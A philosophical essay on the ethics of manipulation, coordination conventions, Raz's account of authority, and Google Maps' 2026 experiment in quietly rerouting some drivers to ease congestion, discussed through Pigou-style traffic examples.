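She also denies that an autonomous person, thinking rationally, would reject all manipulation. She considers it a pervasive part of human life, and often benign or even valuable. Her most notable example is the cultivation of romantic love, which often involves a good deal of manipulation and may require it. In the first weeks of a romance, a man might wait a few hours before answering messages, hide his nerves, and pick a restaurant for its flattering light. Many women would be sorry if he stopped doing these things and frankly told them his merits and defects instead.

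The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies on behalf of autonomy. One is that false beliefs can damage a person's ability to achieve ends she chose autonomously, even when they leave her values and powers of reasoning intact. Suppose the woman wants children, and the man, who doesn't, lets her think he does. She chooses him freely, but the choice no longer leads to the family she wants. It seems fair to call this a loss of autonomy. He also substitutes his ends for hers, because she will spend years on the life he wants, believing it is leading to the one she wants.

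Defenders of autonomy can also say that manipulation an autonomous person would consent to, such as the flattering light, is not wrongful. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Buss. If an autonomous person would welcome some manipulation, then influence can't be an affront to autonomy just because it is non-rational, and we need to know what she would refuse and why. Still, Buss's example shows only that she would not refuse all manipulation, and it gives us no reason to think she would accept the deception about children.

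Some courtship is much less benign than dim lighting. In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, Eric Cave describes a scene from a book about pickup artists in which one of them, Ross Jeffries, demonstrates his technique on an uninterested waitress. He asks questions that bring back past feelings of sexual attraction, links the feelings to certain gestures, touches and objects, and then uses these to evoke the feelings again. Popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of such methods. But even if this one worked, the waitress's feelings would come from other occasions, so they would give her no evidence about Jeffries. A man who charms her by being funny at least gives her some idea of what an evening with him is like.

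Jeffries uses neither force nor threats, and he need not lie. Those whom philosophers call sexual liberals find such a seduction unobjectionable if it also doesn't take advantage of anyone's desperate circumstances. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* defends a stricter view, on grounds of autonomy and consistency, that there is always a presumption against some seductions of this kind. The waitress's case supports that view, because she would hardly have gone along with Jeffries if she had known he was giving a lesson to two other men at his table.

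Patricia Greenspan thinks autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, although it still puts important limits on them. She suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of the relationship, and these vary. A son can expect his mother not to exploit his affection for her, while a customer can't expect much restraint from a salesman he has never met. Noggle likewise held in 1996 that friends and lovers implicitly agree to renounce manipulation, though people in general do not. Buss thinks love may require manipulation, but much of this disagreement is over what counts as manipulation. Noggle's lovers agree not to try to lead each other astray, and a man can choose a flattering table without trying to do that.

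### A word with blurred edges

Noggle and Cohen published rival books on manipulation within months of each other, and De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a debate between them for September 2026. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), Cohen gives up the search for a definition. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, with no set of features that is necessary and sufficient. He argues that calling something manipulation involves a metaphor, "mechanification", in which one person operates another like a machine.

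The metaphor fits better the more of these features are present: the influencer means to work on the person in this mechanical way, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities and isn't open about it; the effects are unwelcome to her; and the influence differs from what we would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees.

The guilt trip has nearly all of these, though Leo's mother is hardly secretive. The suit has few of them, mainly because interviewers expect suits. So Cohen can explain why we hesitate to call the suit manipulation, whereas a strict definition has to include it or leave it out. But his account helps less with cases in the middle. In one of his own examples, your small daughter won't change out of her pyjamas and makes you late for a meeting. You know your colleague easily feels slighted, so you send her a somewhat more dramatic explanation.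 The message plays on her sensitivities, and you would rather she didn't know that. It also spares her feelings, and people send such messages every day. Cohen counts it as manipulation, but someone who called it only a white lie would miss little.

Cohen also claims that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and that it seems so only because the most extreme examples are bad. His main evidence is that it is useful as a "social lubricant", and he adds that it can work where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. For example, telling the colleague with the slides that his insecurity was holding up the meeting would only make him more insecure.

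Critics could reply that a practice can be indispensable and still have something bad about it, as with surgery, where cutting people open always needs a justification. Cohen might answer that everyone would give up surgery if pills worked as well, while hardly anyone wants to be rid of smiles and compliments. That is true of smiles, but less true of the dramatic message, which most of us would rather not have had to send.

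Whether manipulation is "typically" bad also depends on what we count as manipulation. If every calculated smile counts, then most manipulation is harmless, because such smiles are far more common than manipulation that ruins lives. Marcia Baron thinks a theory should explain why the word usually expresses disapproval. Allen Wood prefers to define such words neutrally, so that we have to identify the facts that make a case wrong instead of relying on the label.

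The standard reply to broad, neutral definitions of manipulation is that they still leave us to ask which manipulation is wrong, and why. This is correct, and Cohen, who says that manipulation is often morally bad, has to answer that question too. But his view still makes a practical difference. Suppose you could calm your colleague equally well by praising his slides or by sending him the agenda a day early. If manipulation is always wrong to some extent, you have a moral reason to send the agenda, but you may have no such reason if Cohen is right.

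Baron takes a position between these two. She holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, but that circumstances sometimes cancel it and sometimes only outweigh it. If the slides really are clear, it is hard to see why sending the agenda would be morally better, so the presumption appears to have been cancelled, if it was ever there. If the slides are a mess, sending the agenda does seem better, but the lie is enough to explain that. Leo's mother, by contrast, told no lie, assuming she really had ordered the turkey, and yet it would have been better to say, "I'd love you to come home, but it's up to you." Cohen can still say that her conduct was bad because of how she treated Leo, and that manipulation in general need not be bad. That makes it more important to know how she differs from the colleague with the compliment.

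### Too much influence and too little

In her 2003 paper "Manipulativeness", Baron examines the manipulator's character. Aristotle thought many virtues lie between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how far we try to influence other people, and also in whom we try to influence, how, when and for what sorts of ends. People with the opposite vice hold back advice that might help, or let a friend drive home drunk. So trying too little to influence others is also a fault, as when someone refuses on principle to soothe a nervous colleague.

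Manipulation can't be defined as going too far in influencing others. A man who gets his way by threats also goes too far, but he is a bully, not a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of someone who overdoes it without manipulating anyone, by continuing to offer rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear them.

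Baron's view is more useful for judging weak manipulation. One remark about a turkey may be no worse than a smile at a grouchy landlord. But if Leo's mother brings up a turkey, a bad hip or an empty chair every time he makes plans, he will never be able to decide anything without first managing her feelings. No single remark has to be serious for this to happen, which may explain why people who complain about a manipulative parent or partner often find it hard to give an example that sounds bad enough.

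Whom we influence also matters. Greenspan observes that people often recommend manipulation to women in particular, at least where women cannot pursue their ends openly. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, says that prisoners' manipulation can be a low-key way of resisting a system that has taken away their normal freedom. A wife whose husband controls all the money might flatter him to get the children new shoes. If he flattered her to keep her from asking about the money, that would be much worse, partly because he has other ways to get what he wants and she may not.

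The ends matter most when everything else is the same. Suppose you praise your colleague's slides to help him relax and get through the meeting, which is what he wants too. Now suppose you have overspent, and you praise his slides so that he will be too pleased with himself to look closely at your part of the budget. You might use the same words, and the slides might really be clear. But he came to the meeting to check the figures, and you have used his good mood to keep him from checking yours properly.

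## Driving on the right and authority that serves those it directs

A driver keeps to the right because she expects oncoming drivers to do the same, so nobody has to persuade her. If they all kept to the left, she would too. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) builds a theory on cases like this, in which it matters little what people do as long as their choices fit together. When a phone call drops, for example, one person should call back while the other waits, but it hardly matters which.

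The simplest version has two drivers, who each choose left or right. Each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents this as Lewis's focal game. Suppose you think the other driver will keep right with probability *p*. Keeping right is worth *p* to you and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*, so keeping right is better if *p* is more than a half. She can reason the same way about you. When both keep right, they are in what Lewis calls an equilibrium, because neither could have done better by acting differently on her own. The same is true when both keep left. Since both patterns give each driver 1, only the drivers' expectations of each other can settle which one they follow.

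A convention in Lewis's sense is, roughly, a regularity that people follow because they expect one another to, and a different regularity would have worked if they had all followed it instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that everyone eats and sleeps, but not by convention. A convention also does not require an agreement. David Hume, whose analysis Lewis revived, imagined two men in a boat who row in rhythm because otherwise they would get nowhere, though they have promised each other nothing.

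The rule of the road affects how drivers pursue their ends but doesn't change the ends themselves. A driver going to see her father in hospital and a driver going to rob a bank both keep right, because both already want to arrive safely. But this is true only where people really don't mind which pattern they follow. Another of Lewis's examples is a party whose guests don't care what they wear, as long as they aren't dressed differently from everyone else. For a guest who covers her hair for religious reasons, clothes are more than a means of fitting in, and a convention of bare heads would pressure her to compromise one of her ends. A convention can also harm people outside it, as in Lewis's example of oligopolists who each set their prices where they expect the others to. The arrangement suits all the oligopolists, but their customers pay more.

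### When one side suits one driver better

Petra and Owen own the only two cars on a small island. Her steering wheel is on the left and his is on the right, so she sees oncoming traffic better when keeping right and he does when keeping left. If both keep right, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If both keep left, the payoffs are reversed, and if they don't match, each gets 0. Both patterns are still equilibria, but whoever picks the pattern now also picks who gains more.

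Coordination has also become harder. If Petra thinks Owen will keep right with probability *p*, keeping right is worth 2*p* to her and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*, so she should keep right whenever *p* is more than a third. She will keep left only if she is more than two-thirds sure that he will too, and he is just as reluctant to keep right. Lewis has a similar case, in which two people rank their possible meeting places in opposite orders. No outcome is best for both, but each would rather meet at the place he likes least than miss the other.

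Suppose Petra tells Owen that from Monday she will keep right whatever he does, and then takes the evening ferry so that he can't argue. If he believes her, he should keep right too, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. She hasn't tricked him, because his belief is true and his reasoning is sound. But he can still complain that the decision wasn't hers to make alone, much as the generous uncle could complain about the nephew who borrowed money from him on a false promise. Her announcement is closer to a threat than to a trick, since it works only because Owen would rather keep to the side that is worse for him than collide. They could have tossed a coin, or they could both have kept right and Petra could have paid for a mirror to help Owen see.

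### Is all coordination a little manipulative?

One might think all coordination involves some weak manipulation. Nobody persuades drivers to keep right by listing the merits of the right-hand side, since it has hardly any that the left lacks. Children learn the convention as passengers, and by the time they can drive, white lines and years of habit have made the right-hand side feel like the proper one.

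But for a driver in Boston, the right has the merit that everyone else drives on it. When the clerk at the car hire desk tells a visitor from London that people keep right here, he changes what she expects other drivers to do, which gives her a real reason to keep right. This is brief rational persuasion, because he has told her something true that bears directly on what she should do. The convention also easily passes the publicity test, since it couldn't guide anyone if it were secret and works better the more widely people know about it. A driver who keeps right out of habit could still explain why if asked, and she would change sides on arriving in Dover. The two men in Hume's boat can coordinate without either trying to influence the other.

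So the claim is true only if manipulation includes every way of changing what people do except arguing for the act on its own merits, apart from what others are doing. That definition seems too broad to be useful, because it would count telling a friend that the others are meeting at a different pub as manipulation. A more plausible claim is that much coordination in practice contains weak manipulation. For example, when nobody at a four-way stop is sure who arrived first, one driver gets another to go with a smile and a wave. But people can coordinate without manipulation, as drivers on a motorway do.

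Changing what someone expects can also involve deceiving him. Suppose Petra tells Owen that the island council has already decided that everyone will drive on the right, when it has never discussed the matter. He expects her to keep right on Monday, and she does, so his expectation is correct and he has a good reason to keep right too. A false story about what people will do can come true because they believe it. Owen still has a complaint, because he would have asked for a coin toss if he had known the question was open, and Petra lied to stop him from asking.

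Giving someone a real reason to act doesn't make an influence legitimate either. A mugger gives his victim a strong reason to hand over her purse, but he points the gun at her in order to create that reason. The drivers coming toward the visitor in Boston also give her a reason to keep right, but they would keep right whether she was there or not. Petra's announcement is more like the gun in this respect, because she made it to get Owen onto the side she wanted.

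### The officer at the junction

Two drivers can toss a coin to decide which side of the road to use, but thousands of drivers need someone to announce a pattern, and they need to believe that the others will follow it. Joseph Raz, whose ideal of autonomy makes a person part author of her life, also developed an influential account of when people should follow such announcements. He called it the service conception of authority because, in it, a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. Its three parts are easiest to follow in an example. Suppose the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a police officer steps into the road to direct the cars.

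According to the dependence thesis, the officer should base her signals on reasons that already apply to the drivers. They have reason to get home, but also to avoid hurting one another and to let an ambulance through, so she can serve them even when her signals displease them. She may hold them for five minutes to clear a queue of buses. But if she holds them so that her brother can get home in time for the football, she makes them serve an end they have no reason to share.

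The normal justification thesis explains why you should follow the officer at the junction. As Finnis (2025) quotes it in *Joseph Raz*, one person normally has authority over another if the second "is likely better to comply with reasons that apply to him" by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The officer can see all four roads and you can't. Even if you could, you would still do better to follow her, because the other drivers are watching her. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. But a racing driver is still subject to the officer's authority, because she can't use her driving skill to know what the other drivers are about to do.

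The pre-emption thesis says that a directive replaces some of your reasons rather than adding to them. When a traffic officer raises her hand to stop you, you shouldn't weigh her signal against the fact that you are late, because she has already allowed for people being late and you would be counting it twice. Finnis explains that, for Raz, a directive combines a reason to act with a reason not to act on certain other reasons, including your own view of the merits. You can still think the officer has made a mistake, and tell her so afterwards. A directive also doesn't exclude every other reason. If she waves you on and a child runs in front of the car, you should brake.

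You let the officer decide when you cross, but you still decide where you are going. She can fine you for ignoring her, and a fine is a form of coercion. But as Burra explains, Raz doesn't think coercion always matters much to autonomy. Coercion by an ideal liberal state committed to protecting people's autonomy need not insult them, and coercion that removes only trivial options may do no harm. The option you lose here, crossing a junction ten seconds earlier, is trivial.

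Raz changed his mind about how much the law adds to a convention. Finnis recounts that in 1979 Raz denied that people have any general obligation to obey the law, even in a good society with a just legal system. Raz then thought that when the law helps to set up a scheme of cooperation, the moral reasons for taking part come entirely from the existing practice. This seems right about an ordinary day on the road, when drivers would have to keep right even if parliament had never passed a law requiring it. It is less convincing about 3 September 1967, when Sweden switched from the left to the right overnight. Swedes had no practice of keeping right that morning, and their reason to do so was that the government had told everyone to. Raz contradicted the 1979 claim in a 1984 essay, and in *The Morality of Freedom* he tied political authority to its "ability to co-ordinate the activities of large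 populations".

Finnis also argues that an authority can coordinate people only if enough of them accept some duty to comply. If each driver obeyed the officer only when he thought her signal was a good one, she would lose the ability to coordinate drivers, which is what justified her authority. Finnis therefore finds it unclear how much room Raz leaves for people to withhold their cooperation, except when a law or a regime is unjust.

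### Standing to give orders

Most Swedish cars in 1967 already had the steering wheel on the left, so most drivers could see better after the switch. But Swedish voters had rejected the change by a large majority in a 1955 referendum. On the service conception, the main question is whether the switch helped Swedes act on the reasons they had, and the vote seems to matter only as far as it bears on that. Many people would say the vote mattered in its own right, because the decision was for the Swedes to make.

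The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall objects more generally that someone doesn't gain the standing to direct you just because you would do better by following them. Suppose your passenger is a retired driving instructor, and you would drive more safely if you did everything she told you. By the normal justification thesis, she seems to have authority over you. But if you ignore her instructions about the mirrors, you don't owe her an apology, though you may be foolish. Darwall thinks that real authority includes the standing to make demands of people and hold them to account, and that her expertise alone doesn't give her this standing.

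A defender of Raz can reply that the junction is different, because your reasons to follow the officer include duties to the other drivers. Suppose there is no officer, and a postman steps in and directs the traffic well. If you ignored him, you would wrong the drivers who were relying on his signals, even though nobody appointed him. The service conception explains this. But the postman couldn't fine you, and it would be odd for him to complain that you had disobeyed *him*. So Raz seems to be right about why you should follow a signal, but Darwall also seems to be right that the standing to demand obedience has to come from somewhere else, such as a public office that is accountable to the people it directs.

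### Matters people should settle for themselves

In a 2006 paper on the service conception, Raz added a second requirement, the independence condition. Someone who meets the normal justification thesis has authority only over matters where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself, such as when to cross a junction, but not whom to marry. Your aunt may have found good husbands for your cousins, and you might well be happier with the man she has in mind. She still has no authority over your marriage, because it is more important that you make that choice yourself than that you make the best one.

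Raz also used the word "independence" for one of his conditions of an autonomous life, which is freedom from coercion and manipulation. That condition is about how other people treat someone, whereas the condition on authority is about which questions others may settle for her. If your aunt gives her opinion on whom you should marry and you gladly take it, nobody has coerced or manipulated you, but it doesn't follow that she had the authority to order the marriage. An officer who clears a junction by shouting about a gas leak she made up is manipulating the drivers, even though she has the authority to decide when they should move.

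The independence condition doesn't answer Darwall. It rules out the aunt's authority but not the driving instructor's, since few people benefit from working out alone when to check the mirrors. It is also hard to apply to cases in between. A government short of doctors might assign each new medical graduate to a town, because some towns would have no doctor if graduates chose for themselves. The need for coordination is real, but where to live and work is a large part of anyone's life. A two-year posting would be easier to defend than a twenty-year one, which suggests that the condition is a matter of degree.

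### Easy to coordinate, easy to corrupt

People who respond readily to one another are easy to coordinate, and they may also be easy to lead into wrongdoing. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, turn this worry into a mathematical result. In their model, each member of an institution has a *net threshold*, the pressure from colleagues it would take, on top of the institution's own rules and incentives, to get her to join in a harmful practice. Each colleague who takes up the practice adds some pressure. Once the total reaches her threshold, she joins in and never stops.

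The institution also has to function, so Harris and Topaz require that every member have some group of at most *r* colleagues who can together exert an influence of at least Λ on her. Suppose *k* members start doing harm. If *k* is at least *r*, they might include the whole group that directs her, so the pressure on her could reach Λ. If *k* is smaller, the safest design spreads the influence evenly over *r* colleagues, and the pressure could still reach (*k*/*r*)Λ. No design can bring the worst case below this amount, which Harris and Topaz call the exposure floor.

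For example, suppose two colleagues can direct any member with a combined influence of 0.8. In the worst case, one wrongdoer puts pressure of at least 0.4 on a member, and two put at least 0.8. If the most easily led member has a net threshold of 0.5, some design will be safe against any one wrongdoer, but no design will be safe against every pair. In general, Harris and Topaz prove that an institution can be both coordinated and safe exactly when the exposure floor is below the lowest net threshold. They also show that one standard of coordination for everyone can be safe for one group and unsafe for another. If every senior employee has a threshold of at least 0.9, a design can protect the senior staff against any two wrongdoers, but no design can do the same for juniors with a threshold of 0.5.

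These results depend on strong assumptions. Everyone's net threshold is above zero, so nobody does harm without influence from colleagues. Harm is irreversible. This part of the model also leaves out protective influence, as when a nurse sees a colleague falsify a record and becomes more careful with her own. Harris and Topaz have not estimated the thresholds or the influences from data on any real institution.

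The most important assumption is that coordination and harm travel through the same channels. Harris and Topaz acknowledge that the conflict would disappear if the channels were completely separate. To support the assumption, they cite Christopher Browning's history of a German police battalion in the Second World War, in which the command structure that organised the men's logistics also transmitted the pressure to take part in killings. The assumption fits the rule of the road much less well, because drivers have a reason to copy each other's choice of side but not harmful behaviour such as drunk driving.

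Even where the assumption holds, the exposure floor only limits how safe people can be if some of their colleagues go wrong. It doesn't show that anyone is pressing or manipulating them now, so it can't support the claim that all coordination contains weak manipulation. It does help explain a familiar danger in offices, where a clerk who has always let her supervisor decide which files she handles first may find it hard to refuse when he asks her to lose one.

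## Routing apps and the drivers sent another way

When a police officer holds one queue of cars so that another can clear, the drivers can see her doing it. This is much harder to see when Google Maps slows some drivers down for the sake of others, which Google reported doing in an experiment in ten American cities. The results appeared in the journal *Nature Cities* in June 2026.

In each city studied in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), the researchers picked roughly 100 stretches of road that regularly became congested. Over six months, they alternated between days when Google Maps worked normally and days when it added an artificial penalty to those stretches in choosing routes. On the altered days, it sent trips that would have used one of those stretches another way if there was a similar kind of route with a similar travel time. The whole city switched at once,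 which makes sense because drivers who stay on a road benefit when others leave it, so they can't serve as a comparison group.

Google Maps recommended a different route for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by a median of about 2% on the targeted stretches, and by about 0.35% on all the affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* puts the effect at 4.6% in Los Angeles and only about 0.5% in some other cities.

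Arora and Kreidieh, who work for Google, don't say how much time the diverted drivers lost or what Google told them. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative American site, puts the loss at about 30 seconds a trip and reports that nobody told the drivers which kind of day it was. If 30 seconds is an average, some drivers lost more. iPhoned says only that it remained unclear whether drivers knew, and that Google would not tell the news site SFGATE whether local authorities did. RedState adds that every author works or has worked for Google Research and that outsiders can't inspect the trip data, though the journal had the paper peer-reviewed.

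Even a thirty-second delay matters when a routing app adds it, though a driver can lose more than that at a red light, because the app is supposed to be helping her find the best way to work.

### Two roads into town

A simple example, adapted from one by the economist Arthur Pigou, shows why anyone would want to send drivers the slow way. Several thousand people drive into town each morning by one of two roads. Road A is long and wide, and always takes 60 minutes. Road B is short and narrow, and takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. It takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and 30 if half of them do.

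As long as anyone is on A, B takes less than 60 minutes, so the drivers on A would save time by switching. If they all know this, they keep switching until everyone is on B and the trip takes 60 minutes. Traffic researchers call the result a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver could get there faster by changing roads on her own.

Now suppose someone sends half the drivers to A. Their trip still takes 60 minutes, but the other half, on B, need only 30, so the average falls to 45 and nobody's trip takes longer than before. If *x* is the share of drivers on B, the average time is 60*x*² + 60(1 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* is a half. Drivers don't reach this split by themselves because each one who joins B slows down everybody already on it, and that delay doesn't lengthen her own trip.

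This version of the example is unusual because nobody has to give anything up. Suppose instead that A takes 70 minutes. If nobody coordinates the drivers, they all still use B and need 60 minutes. The average time is now 60*x*² + 70(1 − *x*), which is lowest, at about 49.6 minutes, when seven-twelfths of the drivers use B. They need 35 minutes, but the other five-twelfths spend 70 minutes on A, ten more than if nobody had coordinated them. Anyone on A needs 70 minutes however the drivers are split, so the planner can only choose how many people lose the ten minutes.

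Google's experiment in San Francisco seems closer to this harsher version. According to iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden*, Google moved some drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280. Those who stayed on the 101 could drive slightly faster, while those who moved sometimes lost a little time.

Routing apps may also be part of the reason that roads like B fill up. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models traffic in which some drivers follow an app and the rest choose between two routes by habit. When the app's users reliably take whichever route is faster, traffic settles close to a Wardrop equilibrium, and if there are many of them, the average journey can get longer. In the worst cases, some cars can't get onto either route and queue at the entrance, even though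 the two roads together have room for everyone. Pigou's town helps explain why the average journey can get longer. If five-twelfths of its drivers took A out of habit, B would take 35 minutes, but it would slow down once those drivers started following an app and switched to B.

Simulations of real cities show mixed effects from routing apps. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) modelled four services in three cities and found that as more drivers used them, the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads. A simulation of Salt Lake City by Arora and eight co-authors (2021) found that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, though in the lighter traffic of the pandemic. These findings are compatible, because an app can alert drivers to an accident ahead and still crowd them onto the same route around it. The 6.5% is also an average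 for the app's users, and doesn't directly measure the effect on drivers already using the side roads.

### Keeping drivers on the slow road

Suppose Joan is on A, which takes 70 minutes, and learns that B is taking 35. Switching would save her 35 minutes and slow the drivers on B by an amount too small to notice. Even if A took only 60 minutes, so that the plan left her no worse off, she would still save nearly half an hour by switching. Everyone else on A can reason the same way, and if they all switch, B will take 60 minutes again. Knowing that the others are staying on A gives Joan a reason to leave it, whereas drivers who know that everyone else keeps right have a reason to keep right too.

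A planner could respond by withholding information from Joan. Toso and colleagues cite several studies in which carefully limiting what drivers know produces better results overall than telling them everything. In *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, Port likewise suggests that a slightly better system may last as long as people don't notice it. But a plan that Joan would abandon if she knew about it fails the publicity test.

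Google's experiment is harder to judge by that test. Many drivers wouldn't bother to change roads for 30 seconds, so the rerouting might have worked nearly as well if drivers had been told about it. According to RedState, the paper says that drivers were unlikely to notice a change. This shows that the effect on each of them was small, but it also means that hardly anyone was in a position to object.

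The town can more easily be open about what it is doing if it uses a rule. It could let cars use B only on certain days, depending on their number plates, or it could charge a toll. Suppose each driver on B pays a toll worth 14.6 minutes of her time, and the town shares the money among the drivers on A, who each get the equivalent of 20.4 minutes. A driver on either road is then as well off as if her journey had taken 49.6 minutes with no toll. Nobody has a reason to switch, and everyone does better than in the 60-minute queue. This holds only if everyone values time equally, though, and in a real town the people on A would tend to be those who most needed the money.

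*Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) proposes a system that rewards drivers for taking a different route and never charges them. It uses traffic data and information about each driver's preferences to choose who gets an offer. In the paper's experiments, congestion on main roads and highways fell by up to 11%. A driver who gets an offer knows that someone wants her to go another way, and she can decline.

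Drivers might also go another way because they want to help. Real traffic may need far fewer volunteers than Pigou's town, where nearly half the drivers would have to give up 35 minutes each. Çolak, Lima and González found in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* that drivers could collectively save a lot of time if routing gave moderate weight to the social good. The Register (2016) reported their estimate that congestion could fall by as much as 30% if even a handful of motorists accepted slightly less convenient routes. That figure comes from a model, and the 2% that Google measured on its targeted roads suggests that actual gains may be much smaller, though Google altered fewer than one trip in fifty. Google could have offered a setting such as "take a slightly longer route when this eases traffic" to see how many people chose it.

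Volunteers may not live near the roads that need relief, and if only considerate people volunteer, they will do all the waiting while other drivers get the clear road. But a driver who has chosen the setting shares the goal of easing traffic, and Google didn't find out whether the drivers it diverted shared that goal.

### Taking turns

The ten minutes Joan loses on A would be easier to justify if she also had her share of mornings on B. Suppose every driver uses B on seven working days out of twelve and A on the other five, with the days staggered so that the right number are always on each road. Over twelve days she spends 7 × 35 + 5 × 70 = 595 minutes driving into town, compared with 720 without coordination. Every driver saves more than two hours, although each loses ten minutes on five of the mornings. When A takes 60 minutes, the drivers can alternate between the roads, and each averages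 45.

If Joan were always on A, she could complain that she was being slowed down so that others could travel faster. If drivers take turns, the ten minutes she loses help to produce time savings that she also gets. She could know everything about the plan and still prefer it to having no plan.

She would still be tempted to cheat. On the days she is assigned A, B takes 35 minutes, and one more car there makes no visible difference. If a third of the drivers ignored the rota and always took B, B would take about 43 minutes. The drivers who kept to the rota would average about 54, which is still better than 60, but they would see the cheats doing better. The rota gives drivers a good reason to do their part, but it also needs some enforcement, or enough people who will do their part while others don't.

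Taking turns doesn't work for everyone. A tourist who drives into town once, on a day when the rota puts her on A, loses ten minutes and never makes them up on a faster day. A regular commuter may have a job interview on one of her slow days. An app could let people swap days or excuse them when they are in a hurry, though excusing them would depend on their honesty.

Under Google's alternating days, unlike a rota of this kind, the people diverted one day got nothing in return the next, because the app then gave everyone the usual routes. A commuter who crossed a targeted stretch and had a reasonable alternative might have taken the detour on one altered day after another. Her neighbour, whose only alternative was much longer, would have stayed on the main road and benefited from the lighter traffic. The commuter may have gained from other people's detours elsewhere on her journey, but the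 design did not ensure this.

### Compared with what?

How much Joan loses on A depends on what we compare her journey with. If nobody coordinated the drivers, she would need 60 minutes, so she loses ten. If she could switch to B this morning while everyone else kept to their routes, she would need 35, so she loses 35. Compared with having no app at all, she may lose nothing. In their Salt Lake City study, Arora and colleagues found that users whose route changed because of Google Maps saved 12.5% of their travel time on average. At that rate, someone with a 40-minute drive saves five minutes, far more than she would lose to a 30-second detour.

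Fossa (2024) discusses this problem in a footnote to *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*. Alan Rubel and his co-authors had written that a navigation system that restricts a driver's choices does so while generally increasing what she can do. Fossa asks whether we should judge the restriction by itself or together with the benefits. It seems wrong to let the benefits settle the matter. An accountant who saves a client £1,000 a year in tax may not quietly give £20 of it to a hospital, even though the client is still £980 better off and the hospital is a good cause.

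Google could reply that the client owned the £20, but Joan doesn't own the fast road. This is a good reply to a complaint about lost time. B takes 35 minutes only because other people are on A, and if every driver claimed a right to a 35-minute journey, nobody would get one. So 60 minutes seems a fairer comparison than 35 for deciding whether the plan has harmed her.

But Joan may also complain that the app misled her, and then it matters what she had reason to expect. Suppose she asks a stranger for the quickest way to the station, and he sends her down a back street to keep the high street less crowded. He has misled her even if she catches her train. According to iCulture, people who open Google Maps expect the fastest or most efficient route for themselves. Google might reply that the app considers more than speed. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*,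 from the University of Minnesota, describes a default mode that minimises a driver's own carbon emissions instead of her travel time. But that mode still looks for the best route for the driver by some measure, and knowing about it would give her no reason to suspect that the app was also weighing other people's journeys against hers.

The detour affects Joan's means more than her ends, and an officer at a junction may also hold her up for the sake of other drivers. But the officer directs her openly. An app that directs Joan for the sake of others while presenting its directions as advice to her leaves her thinking that she is still making her own judgement about her journey.

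Fossa also considers a company that plans routes to take potential customers past particular shops. He argues that doing this without the driver's explicit consent would violate her independence, a condition of autonomy that goes back to Raz and that the philosopher John Danaher applies to algorithms. The company could use the same technique as Google's experiment, a hidden penalty on some roads that makes others look better. Clearing a motorway is a much better purpose than bringing customers to shops, but a driver who sees only the recommended route can't tell which purpose it serves.

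Fossa doesn't think delegating routes is bad for autonomy in general. It frees people's attention for things they care about more, and it helps them find a hospital in a city they don't know. As a remedy, he suggests letting people set the criteria for their routes, but he notes that what someone wants from a route depends on the day. She may prefer to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, but not when she is rushing to hospital. Joan might be glad to take the long way for other people's sake on most mornings and hate it when she is late. A setting she chose in January can't account for this unless she can easily override it in the car.

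This matters more once cars drive themselves. A driver can ignore a recommended route, but as Fossa observes, an automated car both picks the route and follows it, so its passenger has much less chance to choose another.

### People who live beside the road

In the version where road A takes 60 minutes, no driver did worse when half of them moved to it, but the averages leave out the people who live along the roads. If there are 3,000 drivers, residents of A now have 1,500 more cars passing their homes each morning, and residents of B have 1,500 fewer.

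In Atlanta, Google's rerouting took traffic off the central highway and spread it over roads mostly around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh say these outer roads kept up higher average speeds even with the extra vehicles. Drivers benefit from higher speeds, but someone crossing the road with a pushchair might prefer slower cars. Lin, in *Autonomous Navigation*, lists other harms of sending traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, including danger to children who play in the street and noise that lowers house values. Google limited such harms by choosing alternative roads of a similar type, so that traffic from one interstate would tend to go to another.

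Ordinary routing, which looks for each driver's fastest route, can be harder on residents. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* reports on Trémuson, a town in Brittany with fewer than 2,200 inhabitants. Its mayor says that as soon as the nearby expressway slows down, apps send cars and heavy lorries through the centre, on a road never meant for them. His office has tried and failed to contact some of the companies. A routing system designed to benefit everyone could help Trémuson, but only if it took account of people who aren't driving.

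Mistakes can have the same effect. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A9 in Scotland as closed and sent drivers down a single-track road without passing places. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* describes residents who didn't dare leave home for several days and worried that an ambulance couldn't get through. Nobody had planned the diversion, but the residents had as little say in it as they would have had in a planned one.

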